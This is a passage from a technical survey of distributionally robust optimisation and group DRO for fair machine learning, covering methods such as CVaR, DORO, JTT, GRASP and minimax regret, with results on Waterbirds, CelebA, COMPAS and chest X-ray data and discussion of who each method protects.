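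Hashimoto and colleagues prove that DRO can prevent this under certain conditions. If a group makes up more than $\alpha$ of both current users and new arrivals, and its loss stays below a threshold that depends on how readily users leave, its share will still be above $\alpha$ in the next round. The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the group's loss, so pushing the worst-case loss below the threshold is enough. They concede that it is hard to verify in practice that this has been achieved. The result also doesn't help a group that rarely tries the service. In their simulation of two groups with 1,000 arrivals each per round, ERM's accuracy on the shrinking group usually fell quickly after about 300 rounds, while DRO's stayed at about 80%.

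They also tested the idea on text completion. They trained ten simple models to predict the next word from the previous one, using tweets from a collection of 366,361 that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. Five models used ERM and five used DRO, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training data. They recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each combination of model and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets with one model's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the model. The researchers fed these answers into a simulation of the feedback loop.

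In the simulation, DRO raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with slight falls for the other group. The workers copied tweets instead of writing their own, and nobody actually left or stayed, so this is better evidence that DRO's completions were useful than that DRO would keep real users. The minority group also ended up more satisfied than the majority, apparently because workers valued completions of slang more than completions of common words. The training loss doesn't measure that difference, so the group with the highest loss may not be the worst served.

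### When the hardest cases are errors

High loss can also mean that the data are wrong. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases. A minority of 100 have a loss of 0.9 each, another 100 have wrong labels and a loss of 2.0 each, and the remaining 800 have a loss of 0.1 each. At $\alpha$ = 10%, CVaR is 2.0. The guarantee for the minority holds, since 0.9 is less than 2.0, but all the weight falls on the mislabelled cases. Halving or doubling the minority's loss would not change the objective. A $\chi^2$ ball of radius 4.5 gives the same result. At $\alpha$ = 20%, half the weight falls on the minority, but the guarantee then covers only groups of at least 200 cases.

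If the clinic has some background information about its patients, it can average out the labelling errors before ranking patients by loss. Li and colleagues let the designer choose core attributes, such as age and race, and compute the average loss for each combination of them. They then find the worst case over these averages instead of over individual losses. Suppose the attributes separate the minority from everyone else, and all the mislabelled cases are in the majority. The majority's average loss is $(100 \times 2.0 + 800 \times 0.1)/900 \approx 0.31$, so at $\alpha$ = 10% all the weight falls on the minority. However, a group that the chosen attributes don't distinguish loses its protection. Li and colleagues use the method to evaluate finished models, not to train them.

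Without group attributes, errors in the data can seriously harm robust training. Zhai and colleagues trained models on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and compared four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. With all 5,049 training cases, two forms of DRO, CVaR and $\chi^2$, did worse than ERM both on average and for the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Both became accurate and stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 cases that ERM fitted worst. When 20% of the remaining labels were flipped, both deteriorated again, while ERM barely changed. The effect of flipping labels is good evidence that DRO is sensitive to noise. The effect of removing cases is harder to interpret, because the 1,000 cases may include people with accurate records whose behaviour was simply hard to predict.

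Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases with the highest losses at each training step and applies CVaR or $\chi^2$ training to the rest. Bariletto and colleagues describe such trimming as an "optimistic" layer. In the clinic example, $\varepsilon$ = 10% would discard the mislabelled cases and shift the weight to the minority. But if the minority had a loss of 2.0 and the mislabelled cases a loss of 0.9, the same setting would discard the minority.

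Trimming improved worst-group accuracy in the experiments. On CelebA, where the model predicts from celebrity photographs whether someone has blond hair, accuracy on the worst of 16 groups was 53.9% with ERM, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with trimmed CVaR. On online comments, which the model classified as toxic or non-toxic, the corresponding figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. However, the guarantee explains little of this improvement. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, yet the trimmed methods worked best at $\alpha$ = 25%, where the guarantee doesn't formally cover a group that small.

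Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that CVaR does the opposite of classical robust estimation, which limits the influence of extreme cases. They model errors in the training data separately from later changes in the population. For a family of linear models with a Wasserstein ball, they prove that corrupting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data adds an error at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, provided that the uncorrupted inputs aren't too spread out. DORO's algorithm has no such bound. But the proof allows the corrupted cases to be anything, so it doesn't guarantee that the method can distinguish corruption from a genuine group that makes up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data.

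### Learning from a first model's mistakes

CVaR training keeps recalculating which examples have the highest loss. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, instead identify the difficult examples once. They first train a model with ERM and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They stop this training early because a model that fit every training example would leave no mistakes to collect. They then train a second model from the start, counting each of the collected examples several times.

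The method, JTT, did much better than CVaR on the worst group in all four datasets, without using group labels on the training data. The task in one of them, MultiNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
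| Online comments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The first model is a fairly crude detector of neglected groups. In Waterbirds, it misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but about four in five of its mistakes came from other groups. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so it hardly mattered which images within each group the model got wrong.

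JTT still needs group labels for tuning. Its settings include how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give the examples that model misclassifies. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a separate set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the ERM figures in the table. A small labelled set can be enough (119 images worked for Waterbirds), but the training images alone don't show that a model should rely on the bird rather than the background.

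An attacker can also cause mistakes by adding poisoned examples to the training data to teach a model some unwanted behaviour. When Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Like Oil and Water*, JTT flagged at least 98% of the poisoned examples as neglected cases, slightly more than its rate for the smallest genuine group. In one test on CelebA, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time with JTT, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped JTT from giving the poisoned examples extra weight. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, no threshold on the loss can reliably separate poisoned examples from those from a minority group.

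The reverse problem affects defences that remove suspicious examples. On a sample of CelebA, one defence reduced the attack's success to almost nothing, but worst-group accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from removing minority examples. Combining the defence with a group robustness method didn't solve the problem, because the defence removed the examples that the other method was supposed to amplify.

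In *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) try to separate neglected groups from random errors by looking at how each case would change the model, as well as the size of its loss. In logistic regression, a case's gradient is its input multiplied by the prediction error. Cases that the model predicts well have gradients close to zero, while badly predicted cases keep roughly their original positions. Members of a neglected group should therefore have similar gradients and form a cluster, while random errors should be scattered. Their method, GRASP, discards isolated points and runs group DRO on the clusters.

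GRASP recovered the true groups in Waterbirds much better than earlier methods. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and chance is about 0, it scored 0.75 with or without added errors, while the best earlier method scored 0.28 without them. The gains in worst-group accuracy are less convincing. On clean Waterbirds data, GRASP reached 68.5%, compared with 60.8% for ERM, 75.2% for an older clustering method called George and 86.7% for group DRO with true labels. On COMPAS, it gained less than half a point over ERM. The paper lists the same average and worst-group accuracies for GRASP on corrupted Waterbirds data as on online comments, and George's results also match across the two datasets, so at least one of those columns is probably a copying error. Zeng and colleagues needed no group labels for tuning, which is an advantage over JTT.

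Scattered errors are also an easier test than coordinated poisoning, because poisoned examples that resemble one another could form their own cluster. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that George gave extra weight to 98.5% of the poisoned examples, and GRASP might have the same weakness.

### Hidden groups and missing records

Some organisations hold data on attributes such as race and income but don't know which combinations matter. In *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) let a model learn the groups. In the neural version of their method, ROME, one network uses sensitive attributes to assign each person partly to several hidden groups, and a separate network for each group makes predictions from the other data. Training minimises a blend of 95% average loss and 5% worst-group loss.

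The researchers then checked the results on groups they had defined separately. On law school data, ROME's lowest worst-group error was 0.813, compared with 0.827 for the best method that kept sensitive attributes out of its predictions. An ordinary network that could use those attributes freely had an error of 0.818. Much of ROME's small gain may therefore come from the attributes themselves, which still affect its predictions through the group assignments.

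Other organisations have demographic records for only some people. *FairSplit* (2026) measures how the benefit of a fairness method shrinks as records go missing. It reports the gap between groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction, not the gap in errors. On a CelebA task, the gap was 52.8 points with ERM. With FairSplit, it was 21.8 points with 10% of the demographic labels missing, 28.0 with 30% missing and 46.5 with 70% missing. The test appears to have removed labels at random, but real records are rarely missing at random. Wang and colleagues mention that people may conceal their gender when applying for jobs in fields that the other gender dominates, because they fear discrimination. The people most at risk may then be those whose labels are missing.

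When demographic attributes are missing, they can be predicted, but *Grad2Fair* (2026) notes that predicted attributes often differ from the real ones, and that using them to correct for bias can make a model less fair. Its method instead uses gradients to detect signs of bias.

All of these methods avoid asking the designer to name the groups in the training data, but each has settings that decide who gets protection:

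| Method | Setting | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR and $\chi^2$ sets | Level $\alpha$ or radius | How small a group can be before it loses its guarantee |
| DORO | Trimmed fraction $\varepsilon$ | How many badly served people it is acceptable to ignore in order to exclude bad data |
| JTT | Length of the first training run and extra weight | Which mistakes count as neglect, and how many ordinary cases each is worth |
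| GRASP | Density needed to form a cluster | How many similar people make a group, when someone with unusual needs may look like noise |
| ROME | Number of hidden groups and weight on the worst | How finely to divide people, and how much average accuracy to give up for the worst-served group |

Tuning these settings for worst-group accuracy doesn't remove the decision, because somebody has to name the groups in the validation data first.

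## Who is protected when groups are named in advance?

An organisation that has group labels for its training data can put those groups into the uncertainty set. Even a very small group then counts in full if the model performs worst on it. But the results depend heavily on which groups are named, and naming a group is sometimes a poor way to help it.

### Training the model and the weights together

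Sagawa and colleagues train group DRO by adjusting the model and a set of group weights $q_1, \dots, q_m$ in turn. The weights sum to one, and each round has four steps:

1. Pick one of the $m$ groups at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size that the designer sets. The higher the loss, the more the weight grows.
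3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.
4. Change the model's parameters to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and $\eta_q$ is 0.01. If the losses never changed, the third group would have 41% of the weight after 100 draws from each group and 93% after 1,000. In practice, as the third group's weight grows, the model gets better at that group, and once another group has a higher loss, weight starts to move to that one.

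For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds of training with $m$ groups, the worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most roughly a constant times $m/\sqrt{T}$. Guaranteeing the same error with twice as many groups takes about four times as many rounds, so dividing people more finely can slow training.

### Why the groups combine an attribute with a label

Sagawa and colleagues designed their groups to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. To make Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A model can then score well by using only the background.

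Such a model classifies 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds correctly, so groups based on bird type alone would reveal no problem. Its worst-group accuracy would be about 85% with groups based on background alone, and zero with all four combinations of bird type and background, because it gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. The groups therefore have to combine the shortcut with the label to reveal this failure.

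The other two datasets follow the same pattern. In CelebA, the groups combine hair colour with gender, and the smallest is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the groups combine the relation between two sentences with whether the second contains a negation word such as "never". Negation words often signal a contradiction in the training data.

### Group DRO needs errors to work on

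Sagawa and colleagues first trained large networks in the usual way, until the networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Group DRO made little difference on two of the three datasets, as expected with so little training loss left. It did much better when they stopped the networks from fitting the data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large parameters (10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds) or by ending training early.

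| Worst-group accuracy on new data (ERM / group DRO) | Usual training | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | no benefit | 66.0% / 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, the same regularisation made ERM less accurate on its worst group. When a model can't fit every example, ERM leaves the errors in the small groups because they add little to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM fitted only 35.7% of the worst group's training images, while group DRO fitted 97.5%.

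Sagawa and colleagues also tried fixed weights that gave every group the same total weight. After tuning, this came within six points of group DRO on the image datasets, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% and 83.3%. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and about 13 points below group DRO, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group. (Later teams found that simple ways of balancing the data can be competitive.)

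On Waterbirds, tuned group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy to 93.5%, from 97.0% with tuned ERM. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. On 4,795 new images with the same mix, ERM would make about 144 errors and group DRO about 312. If waterbirds on land are ERM's worst group, errors on them would fall from about 20 to at most 5. This trade makes sense if backgrounds may change after training, but is hard to defend if they won't, since nobody has a special obligation to waterbirds on land.

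### Grouping by the disparity or by its cause

Researchers deliberately built a known shortcut into the Waterbirds dataset. A hospital is more likely to notice that its model makes more errors on one sex, without knowing why, and to respond by training with the sexes as groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of response works.

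In one real case, a chest X-ray model did better for one sex, and rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. Researchers later found that the model was treating chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared in different proportions in men and women. On test images balanced for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

Alloula and colleagues recreated this pattern in four datasets. Each has a label $Y$, a shortcut attribute $A$, and an attribute $S$ along which the disparity appears:

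| Dataset | Label $Y$ | Shortcut $A$ | Attribute $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

In the training data, $A$ matches $Y$ in 95% of cases in one $S$ group and 80% in the other. In the test data, $A$ matches $Y$ in half of cases in both groups. A model that relies on $A$ therefore looks better for one $S$ group during development, although $S$ is not the cause.

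The researchers compared ERM with four methods. Group DRO and resampling, which draws equally from every group, reweight the groups. The other two change the model, one by giving each group its own final layer and the other by making the model represent different groups alike. They tried up to 15 groupings per method, including random groups and groups with deliberately wrong labels, and ran each setting three times. They report a total of 306 models, although 15 groupings with the two reweighting methods alone would make 360.

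Grouping by $S$ harmed performance on the test data in 10 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset. Alloula and colleagues report no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two combinations unaccounted for. The next table shows results for the $S$ groups, averaged over the datasets and the two reweighting methods. The second column gives the share of training cases in which $A$ and $Y$ don't match when every group has equal weight.

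| Training groups | Mismatched cases | Accuracy on the worse $S$ group | Gap between $S$ groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 12.5% | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random | 12.5% | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| $S$ | 12.5% | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| $A$ and $Y$ | 50% | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| $A$, $Y$ and $S$ | 50% | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by $S$ did about as well as grouping at random. The drop from 0.705 to 0.694 is less than half the standard deviation between runs, so it is weak evidence that grouping by $S$ harmed the worse $S$ group, but there is no sign that the group benefited. Grouping by the shortcut and the label raised the same group's accuracy by 0.074, about three standard deviations.

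The mismatched cases explain the difference. A model learns not to rely on $A$ only from these cases, which make up half of the test data but only an eighth of the training data. Even if all the weight went to the $S$ group with more of them, their share would rise only to 20%.

Alloula and colleagues make this precise by measuring how closely each grouping can bring the training data to the test data. The three attributes form eight combinations, all equally common in the test data. If $p_j$ is the share of combination $j$ in the reweighted training data, their figures match the divergence

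$$D = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

which is zero when the two mixes are identical. (They write the divergence in the other direction, which would give different numbers.) $D$ is 0.527 without reweighting, and no weights on the $S$ groups can lower it. Grouping by $A$ and $Y$ lowers it to 0.113. The remainder arises because four in five of the mismatched cases still come from the same $S$ group, and adding $S$ to the grouping brings $D$ to zero. Across datasets and methods, the correlation between a smaller divergence and better test performance was between 0.73 and 0.97.

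The study is good evidence that a badly served group isn't always the right group to train on, but it can't show how often that happens in practice. The researchers planted the pattern and knew the test distribution, which a hospital rarely knows. They also made the two $S$ groups equal in size, so resampling by $S$ left the mix of training data unchanged and had little chance to help. Resampling might work better for a group that does badly because it has few records. Most of ERM's average gap between $S$ groups came from MNIST, where the gap was 0.194, compared with at most 0.052 in the other datasets. Alloula and colleagues' advice to avoid mitigation when the cause is unknown goes further than tests of one kind of bias can support.

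### Groups hidden inside groups

Broad groups can hide serious harm at their intersections. Suppose a clinic has 250 patients in each combination of age and sex, with these error rates:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Men | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Both sexes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the designer names women, men, younger patients and older patients as the groups, every group has an error rate of 20%. Group DRO would select this model over one with an error rate of 21% for everybody, even though the second would be far better for older women. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. Alloula and colleagues cite that work as an example of how disparities can be missed entirely when nobody looks at intersections. They also mention a study of clinical risk models in which performance often varied more within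 four common ethnic categories than between them.

Naming every intersection solves the problem in principle, but ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups, many of them tiny. A model can fit a tiny group's training examples and still fail on new members of that group. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 5,600. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$, the correction was too large and favoured small groups at the expense of large ones.

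*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness by giving each group its own uncertainty set. The method replaces each group's loss with the worst loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon_g$ of that group's data, then minimises the largest of these worst-case losses. The radii $\varepsilon_g$ can then follow the evidence reading of an uncertainty set, while the maximum over groups can follow the claims reading.

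Privacy protection can limit how much a small group gains from being named. Differentially private training caps each record's influence so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* that, over a long training run, this also caps a group's contribution to each step in proportion to its size, however often the algorithm samples the group. The cap for a group of 50 is a hundredth of the cap for a group of 5,000, so larger groups can outweigh it.

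### When the group labels are wrong

A person's recorded group can also be wrong, for example because the records are out of date or somebody guessed it from a postcode or a photograph. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) work out how much damage such errors can do. They study fairness constraints, such as a rule that a model must identify about the same share of high earners in every racial group as it does overall, but the argument also applies to error rates in group DRO.

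Let $\gamma$ be the share of a group's true members whom the records place elsewhere, and suppose the recorded group is the same size as the true group. The model's error rate on the true group is then at most $\gamma$ higher than on the recorded group. For example, suppose 100 of a clinic's patients are deaf, but the records list 20 of them as hearing and 20 hearing patients as deaf. The model misdiagnoses 10 of the 100 patients recorded as deaf. If those 10 are all deaf, and the model also misdiagnoses the 20 deaf patients recorded as hearing, its error rate on deaf patients is 30%, which is 20 points higher and the most the bound allows.

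Wang and colleagues moved between 10% and 50% of the people in US census data and Taiwanese credit card data to a random wrong group. As more people were moved, ordinary training still met the constraints on the recorded groups but violated them more and more on the true ones. Two robust methods met the constraints on the true groups on average, however many people were moved. One requires the constraint to hold for every distribution within $\gamma$ of the recorded group's distribution. The other uses a small second dataset, with both true and recorded groups, to narrow down what the true groups could be. Both made more prediction errors overall than ordinary training, and the first generally made more than the second.

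Rough labels can be good enough for stopping a model from relying on a shortcut. When Alloula and colleagues corrupted half of the labels for $A$ and $Y$ groups, accuracy on the worse $S$ group was still 0.741, compared with 0.705 for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Rough labels still give extra weight to many of the cases that contradict the shortcut, but promising groups equal treatment requires knowing who belongs to which group.

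### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Real data often contain several shortcuts, and a designer may know about only one. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, which they called a Whac-A-Mole dilemma. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses a simple linear model to work out when such a fix leaves groups worse off.

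In Alavi's model, the relevant features and the shortcuts each add strength for or against the right label. Removing a shortcut removes its strength from the total. A group gets correct predictions if the total strength for the right label is greater than the total against it. Suppose the bird itself has a strength of 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. The table shows the strength for the right label minus the strength against it, so a negative number means a wrong prediction.

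| Group | Nothing removed | Watermark removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Only the background misleads | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Both mislead | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Removing the watermark lowers the scores of images on which only the background is misleading, because the watermark had helped offset the background. The lowest score overall still rises, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that, for the linear model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can turn a particular group's predictions from right to wrong. Removing every shortcut is unnecessary if the relevant features outweigh all the shortcuts that remain.

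Alavi found the same pattern in bird photos with both shortcuts, by training on copies with changed backgrounds or watermarks. Removing only the watermark shortcut raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photos where only the background was misleading. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. UrbanCars also has two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object. JTT closed the gap due to the background but widened the gap due to the object to 16.4 points.

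A designer who knows every shortcut may still have no training examples from the groups that matter most. In another of Alavi's experiments, on 8,000 images of cats and dogs, four shortcuts each matched the label 95% of the time. All four fail to match the label in about one image in 160,000, so the training data would usually contain no such image. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 70.9% for training on images edited to remove all four shortcuts.

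The training data alone also cannot identify the shortcuts. Alavi cites a 2022 result by Yong Lin and colleagues that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will keep predicting the label. If every waterbird in a dataset is on water and every landbird on land, the images fit a rule about birds and a rule about backgrounds equally well. Somebody has to supply the missing information, for example by labelling groups or deciding which edits leave the right answer unchanged.

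Mistakes in that information can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. For the model trained to ignore only the background, it fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edited images had the bird swapped for one of the other type but kept the old label.

### Groups for training and groups for judging

Group DRO's formula uses groups both to steer training and to define whose errors count in the result, but the groups can be different for each purpose. In the chest X-ray case, a hospital might judge its model by how well it serves each sex but train it with groups based on chest drains and disease. Alloula and colleagues recommend changing the groups only for training, and they kept the evaluation groups fixed throughout.

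Once the hospital has chosen the groups it will use to judge the model, it can compare training groups by experiment and keep the ones that give the best results for the worse-served sex. The training groups are only a means to that result, so a large training weight doesn't imply a stronger moral claim. Patients with chest drains but no disease, for example, may get a large weight because training on them teaches the model to ignore the drains.

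Separating the two jobs weakens the guarantee. The worst-group loss is an upper bound on the loss of any blend of the training groups, but women are generally not a blend of groups defined only by drains and disease. The hospital therefore has to measure the results for each sex. It can restore the bound by also splitting the training groups by sex, since women are then a blend of the groups that contain women. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, the corresponding grouping by $A$, $Y$ and $S$ gave the best average results for the worse $S$ group.

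Finer groups contain fewer images. Alloula and colleagues had about 3,200 chest X-rays, and their rarest combinations had only about 40 images each. This may be why JTT did badly when they used fine groups to choose its settings. The resulting model had a 68% chance of ranking a random patient with the disease above one without it, compared with 79% when they chose the settings using $A$ and $Y$ alone and 74% for ERM.

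Evidence can also inform the choice of groups used to judge the model, for instance by showing that error rates differ widely within an ethnic category. But whether those differences matter depends on what the hospital owes its patients. Wang and colleagues add that the available categories already reflect decisions about who collected the labels, in what context and with what assumptions. The hospital can find out by experiment whether grouping by chest drains narrows the gap between men and women, but not whether it should be comparing men with women or night admissions with day admissions.

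## Should a group's errors be compared with zero or with the best achievable?

After choosing which groups to compare, a hospital still has to decide what makes one group worse off than another. Group DRO compares raw losses, which sets zero as the target for every group. But some groups are harder to predict than others for any model. If half the patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the other half, any model will be wrong for half of all the patients with those symptoms.

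The main alternative is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss that any model in the same class could reach on that group. The difference is the group's regret:

$$\text{Regret}_k(\theta) = C_k(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} C_k(\theta')$$

Minimax regret optimisation finds the model with the smallest maximum regret. Manski's treatment example used the same criterion across possible states of the world, only one of which is real, whereas the groups here are all real and have to share one model.

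### How the noisiest group takes over

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows the problem with raw loss in a small example. One source always produces 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. A model must give the same estimate for both sources, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. For example, 0.3 has an expected loss of $\frac{1}{2}(0.3^2 + 0.7^2) = 0.29$ on the coin.

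| Estimate | Loss on constant source | Loss on coin | Regret on constant source | Regret on coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Choosing 0.6 gives the lower worst-case loss (0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3), but choosing 0.3 gives the lower worst-case regret (0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6). Moving from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the coin's loss by 0.03 and increases the constant source's loss by 0.21.

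Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) explain why this happens in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*. With squared loss, a group's expected loss is the model's expected squared distance from the true average outcome for each input, plus the noise in the labels. The noise is the same for every model, so it makes no difference when training on a single distribution, but it varies between groups and so affects which group has the highest loss. Regret subtracts the noise, so minimising the worst regret is the same as minimising the worst squared distance from the true averages, after subtracting the smallest squared distance that the model class allows for each group.

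If the model can give any estimate, minimizing worst-case loss gives 0.5, the coin's own average. The coin's loss is then 0.25 and the constant source's is 0.16. The estimate would still be 0.5 if the constant source produced any other number from 0 to 1. Minimizing worst-case regret gives 0.3, halfway between the two averages. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for linear regression, one group alone determines the group DRO solution exactly when no other group has a higher loss under the first group's own best model.

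### Where regret picks the worse model

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that goes the other way. Three models have the following losses on two sources (with 0.01 in place of their arbitrarily small $\epsilon$):

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Regret on A | Regret on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |

Minimising worst-case regret selects model 2, while minimising worst-case loss selects model 3. Compared with model 3, model 2 lowers source A's loss by 0.01 and raises source B's by 0.50, so Agarwal and Zhang call model 3 arguably the right choice. Regret is misleading here because it measures source A's loss against that of model 1, which is terrible for source B. They suggest that this can happen when the groups' best models are very different, possibly because of overfitting. If model 1 had memorised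 A's training cases, its loss of zero would not indicate what loss is achievable on new cases from A.

Comparing minimax regret and DRO on worst-case regret or worst-case loss can't settle which measure to use, because minimax regret by definition gives the lowest worst-case regret and DRO gives the lowest worst-case loss. For example, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) prove in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* that DRO can have much higher regret than necessary, by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions, while minimax regret achieves the best possible rate. (Both achieve the same rate as the possible shift shrinks to zero.) That is a good reason to avoid DRO if the goal is low regret, but it doesn't show that low regret should be the goal.

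Regret has a statistical advantage. With squared loss and a convex model class, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the gap between the trained model's worst-case regret and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training cases. For DRO, the corresponding gap in worst-case loss can't in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Stating which results are acceptable

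Raw loss and regret are both special cases of a more general formula, in which the designer subtracts a baseline constant $r_k$ from each group's loss before comparing the groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_k \; \big( C_k(\theta) - r_k \big)$$

A higher constant gives a group lower priority, because training treats more of its loss as acceptable. Only the differences between constants matter, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the solution. Equal constants give group DRO, and setting each constant to that group's lowest achievable loss gives minimax regret. Sagawa and colleagues' correction for small groups also fits the formula, with $r_k = -C/\sqrt{n_k}$.

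Słowik and Bottou show that ordinary training also fits the formula above. Their Theorem 3 is the converse of the result that links DRO to reweighting. If $w^*$ is a local minimum of the average loss on some mixture of the groups, then it is also a local minimum of the formula with $r_k = C_k(w^*)$. With these constants, every group's difference is zero at $w^*$, so a nearby model could do better only by lowering every group's loss at once. That would also lower the average loss on the mixture, but $w^*$ already has the lowest average nearby.

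In their toy problem, the ERM classifier misclassifies 3% of the majority and 42% of the minority. If it minimised the average error rate, it would also solve the worst-case problem with constants of 0.03 for the majority and 0.42 for the minority. Ordinary training would then be the same as worst-case training by someone who accepts an error rate 39 points higher for the minority.

For Słowik and Bottou, choosing the constants therefore means describing which results are acceptable, and they expect this to be controversial. They suggest that constants may be a better way to state the choice than group weights, because constants have useful reference points. This seems right, since many patients could judge whether an error rate of 42% is fair to them, but few could judge a training weight of 25%.

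### Does poor data excuse poor results?

Słowik and Bottou argue against equal constants by describing a group whose examples come from bad cameras. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0.40 for this group and 0.05 for everyone else. Group DRO would raise everyone else's loss from 0.05 to 0.39 if that lowered the bad-camera group's loss from 0.41 to 0.40. Minimizing the largest regret would prevent this change, because the largest regret would rise from 0.01 to 0.34.

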